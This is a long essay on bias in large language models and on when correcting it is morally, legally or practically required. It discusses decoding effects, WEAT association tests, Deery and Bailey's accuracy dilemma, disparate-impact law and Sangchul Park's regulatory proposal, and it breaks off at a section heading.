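# Whether and when bias mitigation in generative language models is required

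## What bias in a language model is, and what it would mean to require its correction

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do tools that translate, summarise documents or sort job applications. From patterns in how people write about one another, a model learns associations between words and groups of people, such as "nurse" with "she" and "engineer" with "he". A model has a bias when it systematically treats or describes groups of people differently. Calling a model biased in this sense does not imply that the difference is wrong. Developers, courts and legislators disagree about when such a difference is wrong and what anyone must then do about it.

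### How a model produces a sentence

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use in *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token. The system adds that token to the text and predicts again, until the answer is complete. (Engineers also use "decoder" for a type of neural network, which is a different thing.)

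A decoder can always choose the most likely token, or it can sample at random, so that a token with probability 0.33 is chosen about a third of the time. Always choosing the most likely token makes text generic and repetitive, so most systems sample, usually with a setting that favours the more likely tokens. Because of this sampling, the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains.

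The decoder, which selects each token using the model's probabilities, affects how much bias appears in the output. Suppose that after "The engineer said that" a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4. Sampling from these probabilities produces "she" in about four sentences out of ten, while always taking the most likely token never produces it, even though the association inside the model is the same.

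### Where group associations come from

Developers train a model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests with good responses. In preference alignment, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that a model that sees enough sentences like "The professor said that he" might come to link professors only with male pronouns.

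Models seem to learn most such associations early in training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 snapshots of models in training. They checked which of two sentences each snapshot gave the higher probability, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in roughly the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was learning language in general, and then stayed roughly level. The preference also tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This is a correlation, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Still, it is plausible that models learn stereotypes from the same word statistics that teach them ordinary facts,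 such as that peonies are flowers.

Training on human feedback changes a model's biases but does not remove them. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations and did not specify the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after instruction tuning as after pretraining, and 3.1 times as high at the end of training. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. The researchers looked for the cause in the instruction-tuning data but found only 7.7 per cent more female than male words, too few to explain the shift.

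Human preferences can also be biased in different directions at once. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. The leading ones favoured the anti-stereotypical sentence for race and religion and the stereotypical one for gender and profession. These opposite biases cancelled out when the scores were averaged, giving a result close to zero that could be mistaken for neutrality.

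Instructions can also introduce bias. Both the developer, who builds the model, and the deployer, who uses it on people (for example, to screen applicants), can write a system prompt, which is text that the software silently places before the user's own words. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same detail about a person's group, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, for 50 groups. Moving the detail into the system prompt made the models' descriptions of groups more biased, and it could also change how the models ranked candidates for scarce resources. A user who cannot see the system prompt cannot trace these effects. Some influences on bias are deliberate. In *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, Ferrara (2023) lists developers' policy decisions as a cause of bias, alongside data, algorithms and the judgements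 of the people who label examples.

### The statistical and the moral sense of "bias"

Take one sentence of model output: "The nurse said she would be back in an hour."

In the statistical sense, a model shows bias if it writes "she" after "nurse" more often than a chosen reference rate. If the reference is an even split between men and women, a strong preference for "she" is a bias. The same preference may not be a bias if the reference is the American workforce, in which most nurses are women, unless it exceeds women's actual share of nursing jobs. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 generally made workers women more often than US labour statistics would warrant, except in the most male-dominated occupations. They add that they use the statistics as a point of comparison and do not hold that a model should match them.

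The choice of reference is not a detail that better measurement could settle. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, list several criteria of fairness, two of which collide here. One asks that a neutral word be equally likely whichever group the text is about:

P(nurse | women) = P(nurse | men)

The other asks that the model reproduce the proportions of some reference text, for each group:

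P_model(nurse | women) = P_reference(nurse | women)

If the reference text links nurses more with women than with men, no model can satisfy both. "Unbiased" therefore has no single statistical meaning.

Whether the sentence is biased in the moral sense depends on whether it wrongs anyone, and we cannot tell that from the probabilities. The same words, perhaps produced by the same association, may be objectionable in one use and not in another. If the model calls an invented nurse "she" in a story, it is hard to see who could complain. If it does so when translating a patient's complaint about a particular male nurse, from a language whose pronouns do not mark gender, the sentence is false and could lead investigators to the wrong person. If the sentence appears in a set of careers leaflets in which every nurse is "she" and every surgeon "he", a school might reasonably object, even though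 no single sentence in the leaflets is false.

Writers often fail to separate the two senses of "bias". Gallegos and colleagues reserve "social bias" for unequal treatment or outcomes that stem from historical and structural inequalities of power, so the term already implies that the difference is wrong. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found no apparent moral concern behind about a third of them. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Using "bias" to mean only a difference makes those questions harder to skip.

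### Kinds of harm

Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for instance when it is stereotyped or left out. Ferrara, who grew up in Sicily, writes in The Conversation that he asked ChatGPT for a joke about Sicilians and got one implying that they stink.

Allocative harm occurs when a person is denied a job, a loan, medical treatment or some other good because of their group membership. For example, a screening tool might rank one of two otherwise identical CVs lower because the name suggests a Black applicant. Researchers look for this with a name-swap test, in which they change only the name, or another marker of a sensitive attribute such as race, sex, religion, age or disability, and compare the outputs.

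A system can also work less well for some people. Gallegos and colleagues cite language-identification software that classed African-American English as "not English" more often than it did standard American English. They classify this as representational harm and Neumann and colleagues as allocative harm, while *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts it in a separate category, "capability fairness". A separate category seems right, because correcting poor performance requires a more capable system, while correcting stereotypes requires changing what the system tends to write.

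The link between representational and allocative harm is less certain than the literature often suggests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes unequal allocation as a direct consequence of biased representation. Blodgett and colleagues found that 30 of the 146 papers they reviewed gave allocative harm as a motive, and that only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Experiments have to test whether a model's associations predict unfair decisions. Blodgett and colleagues also insist that a demeaning portrayal is harmful in its own right, whether or not it leads to unequal allocation.

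### Where correction can happen

Bias mitigation, or debiasing, is any deliberate change that aims to reduce bias. There are six places to make one:

- Data: the developer removes, adds or reweights training text.
- Training: the developer changes what the training process rewards.
- Decoding: the developer or deployer adjusts the token probabilities, or the rule for picking from them.
- System instructions: the developer or deployer tells the model, in the system prompt, how to write about groups.
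- Output filter: a second program blocks or rewrites the finished text.
- The decision downstream: the deployer changes how people use the output, for example by having a recruiter review every rejection.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That follows if the aim is to remove the association, but a deployer may be able to prevent a harm with the association still in place, since a recruiter can overrule a bad ranking. The effects of early correction are also not easy to control. Yahia and colleagues compared models whose training text differed only in whether it included Reddit. The one without Reddit scored closer to neutral on gender in both of their tests, but its race scores rose on one test and fell on the other.

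Later corrections have their own faults. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop where participants pointed out that content filters can work against the people they are meant to protect, for example by blocking members of a minority who reclaim a slur.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

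American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer instructs a model to prefer men. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is unlawful unless the business needs it.

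JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine of disparate impact to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power. Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Ogletree Deakins sets out the steps of a claim. The worker first identifies a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

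Correcting a model to reduce the risk of liability under one doctrine can increase it under the other. An employer whose screening tool rejects more women risks a disparate-impact claim by leaving it alone, and a disparate-treatment claim by adding points to every woman's score. The federal government now emphasizes the second risk. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion binds no court and, as the National Law Review notes, does not change Title VII. Several states, including California, Colorado and New York, have kept or expanded liability for disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.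 In October 2026 Law360's *Employment Authority* reported that a case about the doctrine was on its way to the Supreme Court.

### What "required" can mean

Calling a correction "required" may mean that someone has a moral duty to make it, that the law compels it, or that the product does not work without it. A translation tool that refers to male nurses as women is inaccurate, so its maker has reason to fix it regardless of ethics or the law. OpenAI may have a moral duty to improve its model's jokes about Sicilians, even though employment law does not cover a joke told to a private user. The law can also make an employer drop a lifting requirement that the employer sees nothing wrong with.

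A moral duty to correct bias is not enough reason for the law to enforce it. A legal duty needs an official definition of the bias, a way to measure it and a penalty, and each of these can be worse than leaving the matter to developers. But some participants at the 2020 workshop thought that companies like OpenAI lacked the standing to settle such questions for society.

It also matters what a duty to correct bias requires. According to Tamkin and colleagues, one participant in the same workshop observed that every dataset is biased in some way, so the task is to address biases that are harmful by moral or legal criteria. Eliminating all bias is impossible if the criteria of fairness contradict one another, and attempting it risks over-correction, in which a model ignores true and relevant differences between groups or favours the group the correction was meant to protect. For example, a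 model that no longer linked ovarian cancer with women would give worse medical answers and help nobody. By contrast, a demand that a screening tool stop ranking identical CVs differently by name targets one behaviour, and a name-swap test can show whether that behaviour has stopped.

Whether a correction of that narrower kind is justified depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who is affected: the user, a third person whom the text describes, or a whole group?
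- How does the text reach them: do they read it themselves, or does someone else act on it without their knowledge?
- Does the correction reduce the harm, or only the score on a test of bias?
- What does it cost in accuracy, in fairness to other people, in legal risk and in openness towards users?

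## The "man is to computer programmer" analogy: whether an association is a harm

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, produced from a large collection of Google News articles. When used to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the vectors gave "homemaker". At that point the association had not led to a woman losing a job or a reader seeing a stereotyped sentence, so the example lets us ask whether an association is a harm by itself.

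### How word vectors produce an analogy

Each vector in the Google News set has 300 numbers. The program adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

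Subtracting one word's vector from another's often captures how the two words are related. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. The same difference is close to the one between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

The word vectors place "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male" because they draw on all the contexts in which the words appear. Counting phrases would have missed this association. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume.

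To see how common such stereotypes were, the researchers generated 150 pairs of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. At least half of the workers found 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, or ovarian cancer and prostate cancer. At least half found 29 stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry, or nurse and surgeon.

The analogies are weaker evidence than they look, because the program that generated them could never have paired "computer programmer" with itself. It compares differences between words, and the difference between a word and itself is zero, which has no direction. Deery and Bailey (2022) report in *The Bias Dilemma* that Nissim and colleagues found a similar limit in some other analogy programs, which cannot return any word that appears in the question. But the stereotype also appears without analogies. Among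 occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were closest to "she", while "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were among the closest to "he".

Bolukbasi and colleagues feared the harm that could result when other software uses word vectors. In their hypothetical example, someone searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory has 127 student pages that differ only in the names. If the search engine uses word vectors that place computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary", it may rank John's page first. That would be an allocative harm.

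Their remedy was to find the direction in the vectors that separates pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and to subtract it from every word that ought to be neutral. "Nurse" ends up equally far from "he" and "she", while "queen" stays female. The section on dialect prejudice covers whether this removes the association or only hides it. A further step makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to every neutral word, but the vectors then lose some differences in usage, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb applied to regulations.

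### A test for associations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the single analogy with a statistical test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People are faster at grouping flowers with pleasant words than at grouping insects with pleasant words. Their test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

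The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as technical and caring occupations, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. The association of one word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that w lies closer to the male words. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) over X − mean s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

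Suppose that X contains "engineer" and "programmer", Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", A is just "he" and B is just "she". With invented similarities:

| Word | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| programmer | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| librarian | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The technical words average 0.15 and the caring words −0.15, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.19, so d is about 1.6 out of a maximum of 2. If every value of s were a tenth as large, the gap would fall to 0.03 and the standard deviation would fall in proportion, so d would still be about 1.6. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, and it can be large even when the associations are weak.

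Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors built from 840 billion words of web text and replicated every human association they tested. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). Male names were associated more with career words, and female names with family words (1.81). They also found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and women's share of those occupations in the United States in 2015.

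That last figure is the strongest evidence that some associations reflect facts. But the correlation shows only that the vectors put occupations in roughly the right order, and vectors that exaggerated every imbalance in the same proportion would correlate just as well. A similar check of first names used by both men and women against the 1990 US census gave a correlation of 0.84. That check concerned gender, and no census could confirm the link between African American names and unpleasant words, because that link reflects how people write about others rather than facts about the people themselves.

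The researchers also tested the names from a field experiment in which employers were 50 per cent more likely to offer interviews to applicants with European American names than to applicants with identical CVs and African American names. The European American names again lay closer to pleasant words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper, states that the researchers simply assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an invitation. They did not test a screening tool, so the result does not show that one built on these vectors would discriminate as the employers did.

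WEAT also has technical faults. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with its results because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. The results depend, too, on which words the researcher lists and how often those words occur in the text.

### Deery and Bailey's dilemma

Deery, a philosopher, and Bailey, a data scientist, argue that if the measurement is right and the vectors really do link women with homemaking, then the vectors are descriptively accurate but normatively incorrect. A model is descriptively accurate if it reflects how people use language, and normatively correct if it reflects how they ought to use it. The "homemaker" association is normatively incorrect precisely because it reflects how people use language.

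We do not always want a device to be normatively correct. Deery and Bailey imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs whatever is morally objectionable in a scene. If someone robs a shop in front of it, the photograph hides the robber, and the police lose the evidence they need to hold him to account. But we do expect normative correctness from people, and a man who makes a sexist remark cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others in his community talk the same way.

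If developers remove the association, the model stops repeating the stereotype, but it becomes less accurate about language and may withhold information that has ethical uses, such as documenting sexism in the news. If they leave it in, the model keeps this information but may spread the stereotype to people who would not otherwise have encountered it, and some of what those people write will train later models. Deery and Bailey think that both choices have drawbacks and that developers can weigh them only case by case.

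Deery and Bailey recommend leaving a language model accurate and controlling what comes out. Orchestras do something similar when they have musicians audition behind a screen. It is hard to rid people of unconscious bias, but the screen stops the jury's attitudes from affecting the result. The appropriate amount of control depends on the task. If someone dictates the sentence "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave", a speech recogniser has to write it down, and a translation program has to translate it. A captioning program should not label a photograph of a woman kitesurfing "a disobedient wife". A chatbot asked how obedient a wife should be must never answer with the dictated sentence.

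This is sensible, but a model can be descriptively accurate about text, about the workforce or about one person, and it can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English, and "he" became "she". They call "she" descriptively accurate about how people use language. But a translation has to be accurate about John's brother, so this example poses no dilemma.

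Controlling outputs also works best when the bias is visible in the output, as it is in a sexist answer from a chatbot. In the search for a PhD student, every page is genuine and no sentence is sexist. The only sign of bias is that Mary's page ranks below John's, and someone has to swap the names to detect it.

### The objection that the text is not accurate either

In 2021, as Deery and Bailey recount, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues disputed the premise that a model's associations are accurate. They argued that large collections of web text under-represent marginalised people, partly because of how sites such as Reddit and Twitter moderate discussion, and that filtering the data leaves racist and misogynistic voices over-represented. A model that learns from such text does not show how people in general use language, so its associations cannot be defended as accurate.

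Deery and Bailey reply that a model might still be accurate about the platforms its text came from. They accept that this may not be the accuracy anyone wants, so they also imagine a model trained on everything anyone has ever said or written, with no group missing. If people talk as though more women than men are nurses, "she" would still appear near "nurse" more often than "he" would. Better sampling would therefore remove the bias that comes from leaving groups out, but not the bias that comes from history.

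The reply shows that the dilemma would remain even with perfect data, but not that existing models face it. Deery and Bailey say that the dilemma arises only when an output is both accurate and morally wrong because of its accuracy, and that if a model is simply inaccurate, there is no accuracy to protect. So anyone who wants to leave an association alone because it is accurate must first show that it is. Associations between gender and occupations match labour statistics, which partly supports their accuracy. The association of African American names with unpleasantness has no corresponding fact to match, so the objection stands in that case.

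### Whether some associations are wrong whatever follows

So far the case for correction has rested on what an association might lead to. Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, think this misses the main reason. They argue that a biased model can be morally wrong regardless of its consequences, just as breaking a promise can be wrong even if nobody suffers.

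The argument comes from the legal theorist Deborah Hellman, who holds that discrimination is wrong when, and because, it is demeaning. On her account, an act demeans people if it expresses that they are of lower worth and whoever performs it has enough power that the message could lower their status, whether or not it does. This explains why many distinctions are innocent. A museum that charges pensioners less does not treat anyone as inferior, and neither does a model that writes about cat lovers more often than dog lovers.

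Yun and colleagues apply the account to Lucy and Bamman's study of stories by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Lucy and Bamman prompted the model with single sentences from 402 contemporary English fiction books, each containing a main character. Female characters appeared more with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters more with politics, war, sport and crime. Yun and colleagues conclude that the stories give women a lower status, which meets the first condition. They think language models meet the second because companies already use them for work such as debt collection.

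Hellman's argument is hard to apply to the word vector behind the analogy. An act can demean someone, but a vector is not an act and has no audience, so any wrong must lie in what somebody does with it. The argument applies better to the stories, though still not easily. A story about a mother who worries about her children demeans nobody. A thousand stories in which the women worry and the men govern might, but no single reader sees them all. The company that sells the tool can see them, and it has the power that Hellman requires. So if the argument works here, the developer has a duty about the pattern of outputs, but nobody has a duty about the vector.

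Yun and colleagues also rely on consequences more than they admit. They reply to Deery and Bailey that the risk of perpetuating harmful patterns outweighs the value of leaving them visible, and they suggest that researchers compare the benefits and harms empirically. This weighing of consequences may well be correct, but they would not need it to defend a duty that holds regardless of consequences.

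Part of the argument still holds. Suppose the program labels the kitesurfer's photograph "a disobedient wife", but she never finds out and nobody who sees the label thinks any less of women. It still seems wrong for a company to label her that way, even if the label reflects how some people talk. A developer should not wait for evidence of harm before correcting outputs like this one.

However, an association score cannot identify these cases. The score was higher for flowers and insects than for European American and African American names, but only the second comparison concerns anyone's dignity. Benchmarks such as StereoSet, which check whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, are designed to build the moral judgement into the test items, but they do not always succeed. Yun and colleagues cite an item in which an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays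 is the stereotype, and one who stars in the football team is the anti-stereotype. It is hard to see whom a model would wrong by preferring either sentence.

### Whether association scores predict behaviour

If most associations are not wrong in themselves, the case for correcting them depends on whether they lead to unfair behaviour. For years researchers assumed that they do. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 papers from a few leading conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its extension to sentences. They knew of no earlier research that had confirmed the assumption.

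To test this, the researchers trained word vectors, measured their gender bias with WEAT, and built them into two kinds of program. One works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, and a program that links farmers with men may get this wrong. The other detects hate speech, and the researchers checked whether it worked equally well on tweets aimed at men and at women. In Spanish, they also tested for bias concerning migrants. They then altered the vectors to weaken or strengthen the bias and repeated all the measurements.

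Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderately high correlation between WEAT and unfair behaviour in a few conditions. In most conditions there was no correlation, or a negative one, meaning that behaviour got fairer as the score got worse. They advise engineers to stop relying on such scores and to test applications directly.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, found a weakness in this experiment. One of the WEAT tests measured whether the vectors linked men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the pronoun task was about doctors and secretaries. A score for one stereotype may not predict behaviour that depends on another. They repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the tasks themselves, and found moderate to high correlations for some measures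 of behaviour and little or no correlation for others.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found little relationship between association and behaviour, using a different association measure. An earlier study by Orgad and colleagues had found that this measure correlated strongly with behaviour when the same dataset was used for both. When *Choose Your Lenses* took the association measure from another dataset, the score explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in behaviour (r² = 0.025).

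Associations can matter for behaviour when the test and the task involve the same words, so the claim that they never matter is too strong. But this is of limited use in practice, because a developer must know the application and have data from it to choose the right words, and can then usually measure the unfair behaviour directly.

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, raise a different doubt. They care about whether a model works equally well for the people who use it, and they point out that the people a word describes are often not the people who write it. They imagine a country where only southerners use the word "northern", and they use it as a complaint. A program that judges whether messages are positive or negative therefore learns that "northern" is negative. If a developer removes this association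 to be fair to northerners, the program gets worse at reading southerners' messages, and northerners gain nothing because they never use the word.

Cabello and colleagues then tested 13 real language models. They measured the association between gender and 60 occupations in three ways, and measured fairness in two ways by comparing how well each model predicted the words that men and women would choose to fill a gap in a sentence. One model, RoBERTa-base, was among the most biased on one association measure but had the smallest gap between men and women on one fairness measure. They conclude that association and fairness are uncorrelated.

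Their evidence only weakly supports that conclusion. They report whether each correlation was positive or negative, but not its size. The scores they publish for the 13 models imply correlations between about −0.2 and 0.2 for five of the six pairs of measures. The sixth is about 0.6, in the direction that the usual assumption predicts. With so few models, one result like that may be due to chance, but a modest link can't be ruled out either. The three association measures often disagreed about which models were biased, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on one of them.

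All of these experiments used word vectors or small models that fill in missing words, none of which had the instruction tuning and preference training that shape a modern chatbot. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that if scores and behaviour do not correlate in simple systems, they are unlikely to correlate in more complicated ones. That argument seems reasonable, though it is not a finding. Later training aims to change how a model answers people, and it may well do so without changing every underlying association.

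### What an association score can justify

An association score takes little work to calculate, and a high one is a good reason to run a test. For example, if a model links African American names with unpleasant words, a company that wants to use the model to screen applicants should first run a name-swap test on those names.

In a few systems, the association practically determines the decision. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a crude program that rates a film review by adding up how close each word is to positive and negative words. With the vectors they tested, changing an actor's name from a European American one to an African American one would lower the rating of the same review. No further experiment is needed in that case, and whoever runs the program ought to correct it.

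A low association score justifies very little, because a developer can lower it by choosing different word lists or by altering the vectors in a way that leaves the application as unfair as before. For the same reason, a legal limit on these scores would protect people poorly. It would push developers to remove the link between "nurse" and "she", which is roughly accurate and often harmless, and a company could comply while its screening tool still ranked otherwise identical CVs by name.

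## Sangchul Park's proposal to leave stereotyping to long-term review

In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, the Seoul legal scholar Sangchul Park (2023, revised 2024) argues that it is too early for lawmakers to intervene against stereotypes in generated text, including by imposing a legal duty to correct them. His argument concerns sentences that people read, unlike the debate over word vectors.

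### The argument and its exceptions

Park complains that researchers tend to assume a language model must have no biases at all. He replies in steps:

1. Suppose the training text represents the population well enough. Then biases in the model are not what causes stereotyping.
2. The cause is a decoder that shows only the most likely token.
3. If the decoder drew tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, stereotyping and under-representation might not occur.
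4. Stereotyping is intricate and depends on context.
5. A long-term review therefore suits it better than immediate legal intervention. Meanwhile, developers can improve their tools for measuring and reducing bias, and regulate themselves.

Park uses the decoder to explain how a model that represents people fairly can still produce stereotyped output. He bases his legal conclusion mainly on how intricate stereotyping is, so evidence about decoders can weaken his case without settling what the law should do.

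Park allows two exceptions. The first is for models trained on old text, which he thinks merit active debiasing because the text may not reflect recent social changes. The second is for models that are fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task such as scoring job applicants, because a stereotype can then turn into an allocative harm. In that case, Park would consider the stricter duties he proposes for systems that hand out jobs or loans.

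### Different duties for different uses

Those duties belong to a larger scheme. Park objects to laws such as the EU's AI Act that impose one package of requirements on every "high-risk" system. He would sort systems by what they do to people:

| Type of system | Example | What the law should secure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | self-driving car | safety |
| Allocative | hiring or credit scoring | fairness and explanations |
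| Punitive | criminal sentencing | accuracy and explanations |
| Cognitive | medical imaging | accuracy, robustness and privacy |
| Generative | chatbot | prevention of infringement and misuse |

For a hiring tool, Park would compare how often qualified people from each group succeed, and he thinks requiring debiasing before release is usually reasonable. For a medical scanner, he would reduce the errors for each group as far as possible, even if the error rates remain unequal. He would not impose a general duty of fairness on generative systems, but he wants lawmakers to address toxic content. His proposal therefore treats a chatbot that produces racial abuse differently from one that makes every nurse a woman.

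The scheme relies on a contrast, which Park takes from a 2017 lecture by the researcher Kate Crawford, between allocative harms, which are immediate and easy to measure, and representational harms, which are diffuse, slow and hard to define. The contrast often holds, but one of Park's own examples does not fit it. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a Black couple as primates. Park classes this as a representational harm, which he would examine from a long-term viewpoint, but it was immediate and its victims were two identifiable people. The label was also false, so no argument about decoders or populations could excuse it.

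Park words the exception for allocative harm too narrowly. He ties it to fine-tuning, but an employer can paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking without training anything. Park's own principle that rules should follow the task a system performs would cover this employer too.

### What different decoders do with the same probabilities

Suppose that after "the nurse said" a model gives "she" a probability of 70 per cent and "he" 30 per cent, and ignore all other words. How often "she" appears depends on the decoder:

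| Decoder | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional sampling (temperature 1) | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 70% | 30% |

Temperature is a setting, T, that makes a decoder more or less adventurous. The decoder raises each probability p to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

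new probability of "she" = p(she)^(1/T) / [p(she)^(1/T) + p(he)^(1/T)]

At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the likelier word's probability becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. Temperatures below 1 raise the likelier word's probability, and temperatures above 1 bring the two words' probabilities closer together.

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, and samples only from those. With a threshold of 0.6, "she" is enough by itself, so the model never uses "he" for the nurse. A threshold of 0.9 leaves the nurse's probabilities unchanged. But if a model gave "he" a probability of 96 per cent for a bricklayer, the same threshold would mean it never used "she".

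So Park is right that a decoder can turn a majority of cases into all of them. Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. When Gadhia and colleagues raised the temperature in their OLMo 3 experiment, women, whom the model tended to over-represent, became less common. Their estimate implies that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 would cut the odds of a woman by about 60 per cent.

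But most chatbots already sample, so Park's explanation covers fewer systems than he implies. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had three versions of the open model OLMo 7B write over three million texts about 220 occupations. They compared four methods: sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, sampling with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, and sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens. The choice of method made very little difference to the share of women in texts from the version that had only been pretrained, but it mattered more in the versions with later training. The experiment did not test Park's worst case, in which the model always picks the most likely token, but it does suggest that a model can stereotype without doing so.

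### Whether web text represents a population

Proportional sampling can at best reproduce the proportions in the training text. Thaler and colleagues also measured these proportions in a sample of the three trillion tokens that OLMo's developers had collected. Women were less common in the text than in the American workforce, and only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The pretrained model under-represented women slightly more than its training text did.

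Park could blame old documents, which would bring the case under his first exception. But *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a distortion that newer text would probably not correct. Across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women looked younger than men in the same roles, though US census data since 2009 show no clear difference between the ages of working women and men. The same pattern appeared in nine language models trained on internet text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, roles more strongly linked with men were also more strongly linked with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

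The internet misrepresents the ages of working women, and outdated text does not explain this, because working women were not systematically younger at any point in those years. Park's exception should therefore cover unrepresentative text, whether or not it is outdated, and it may then apply to most models trained on the web.

### Whether sampling reproduces real proportions

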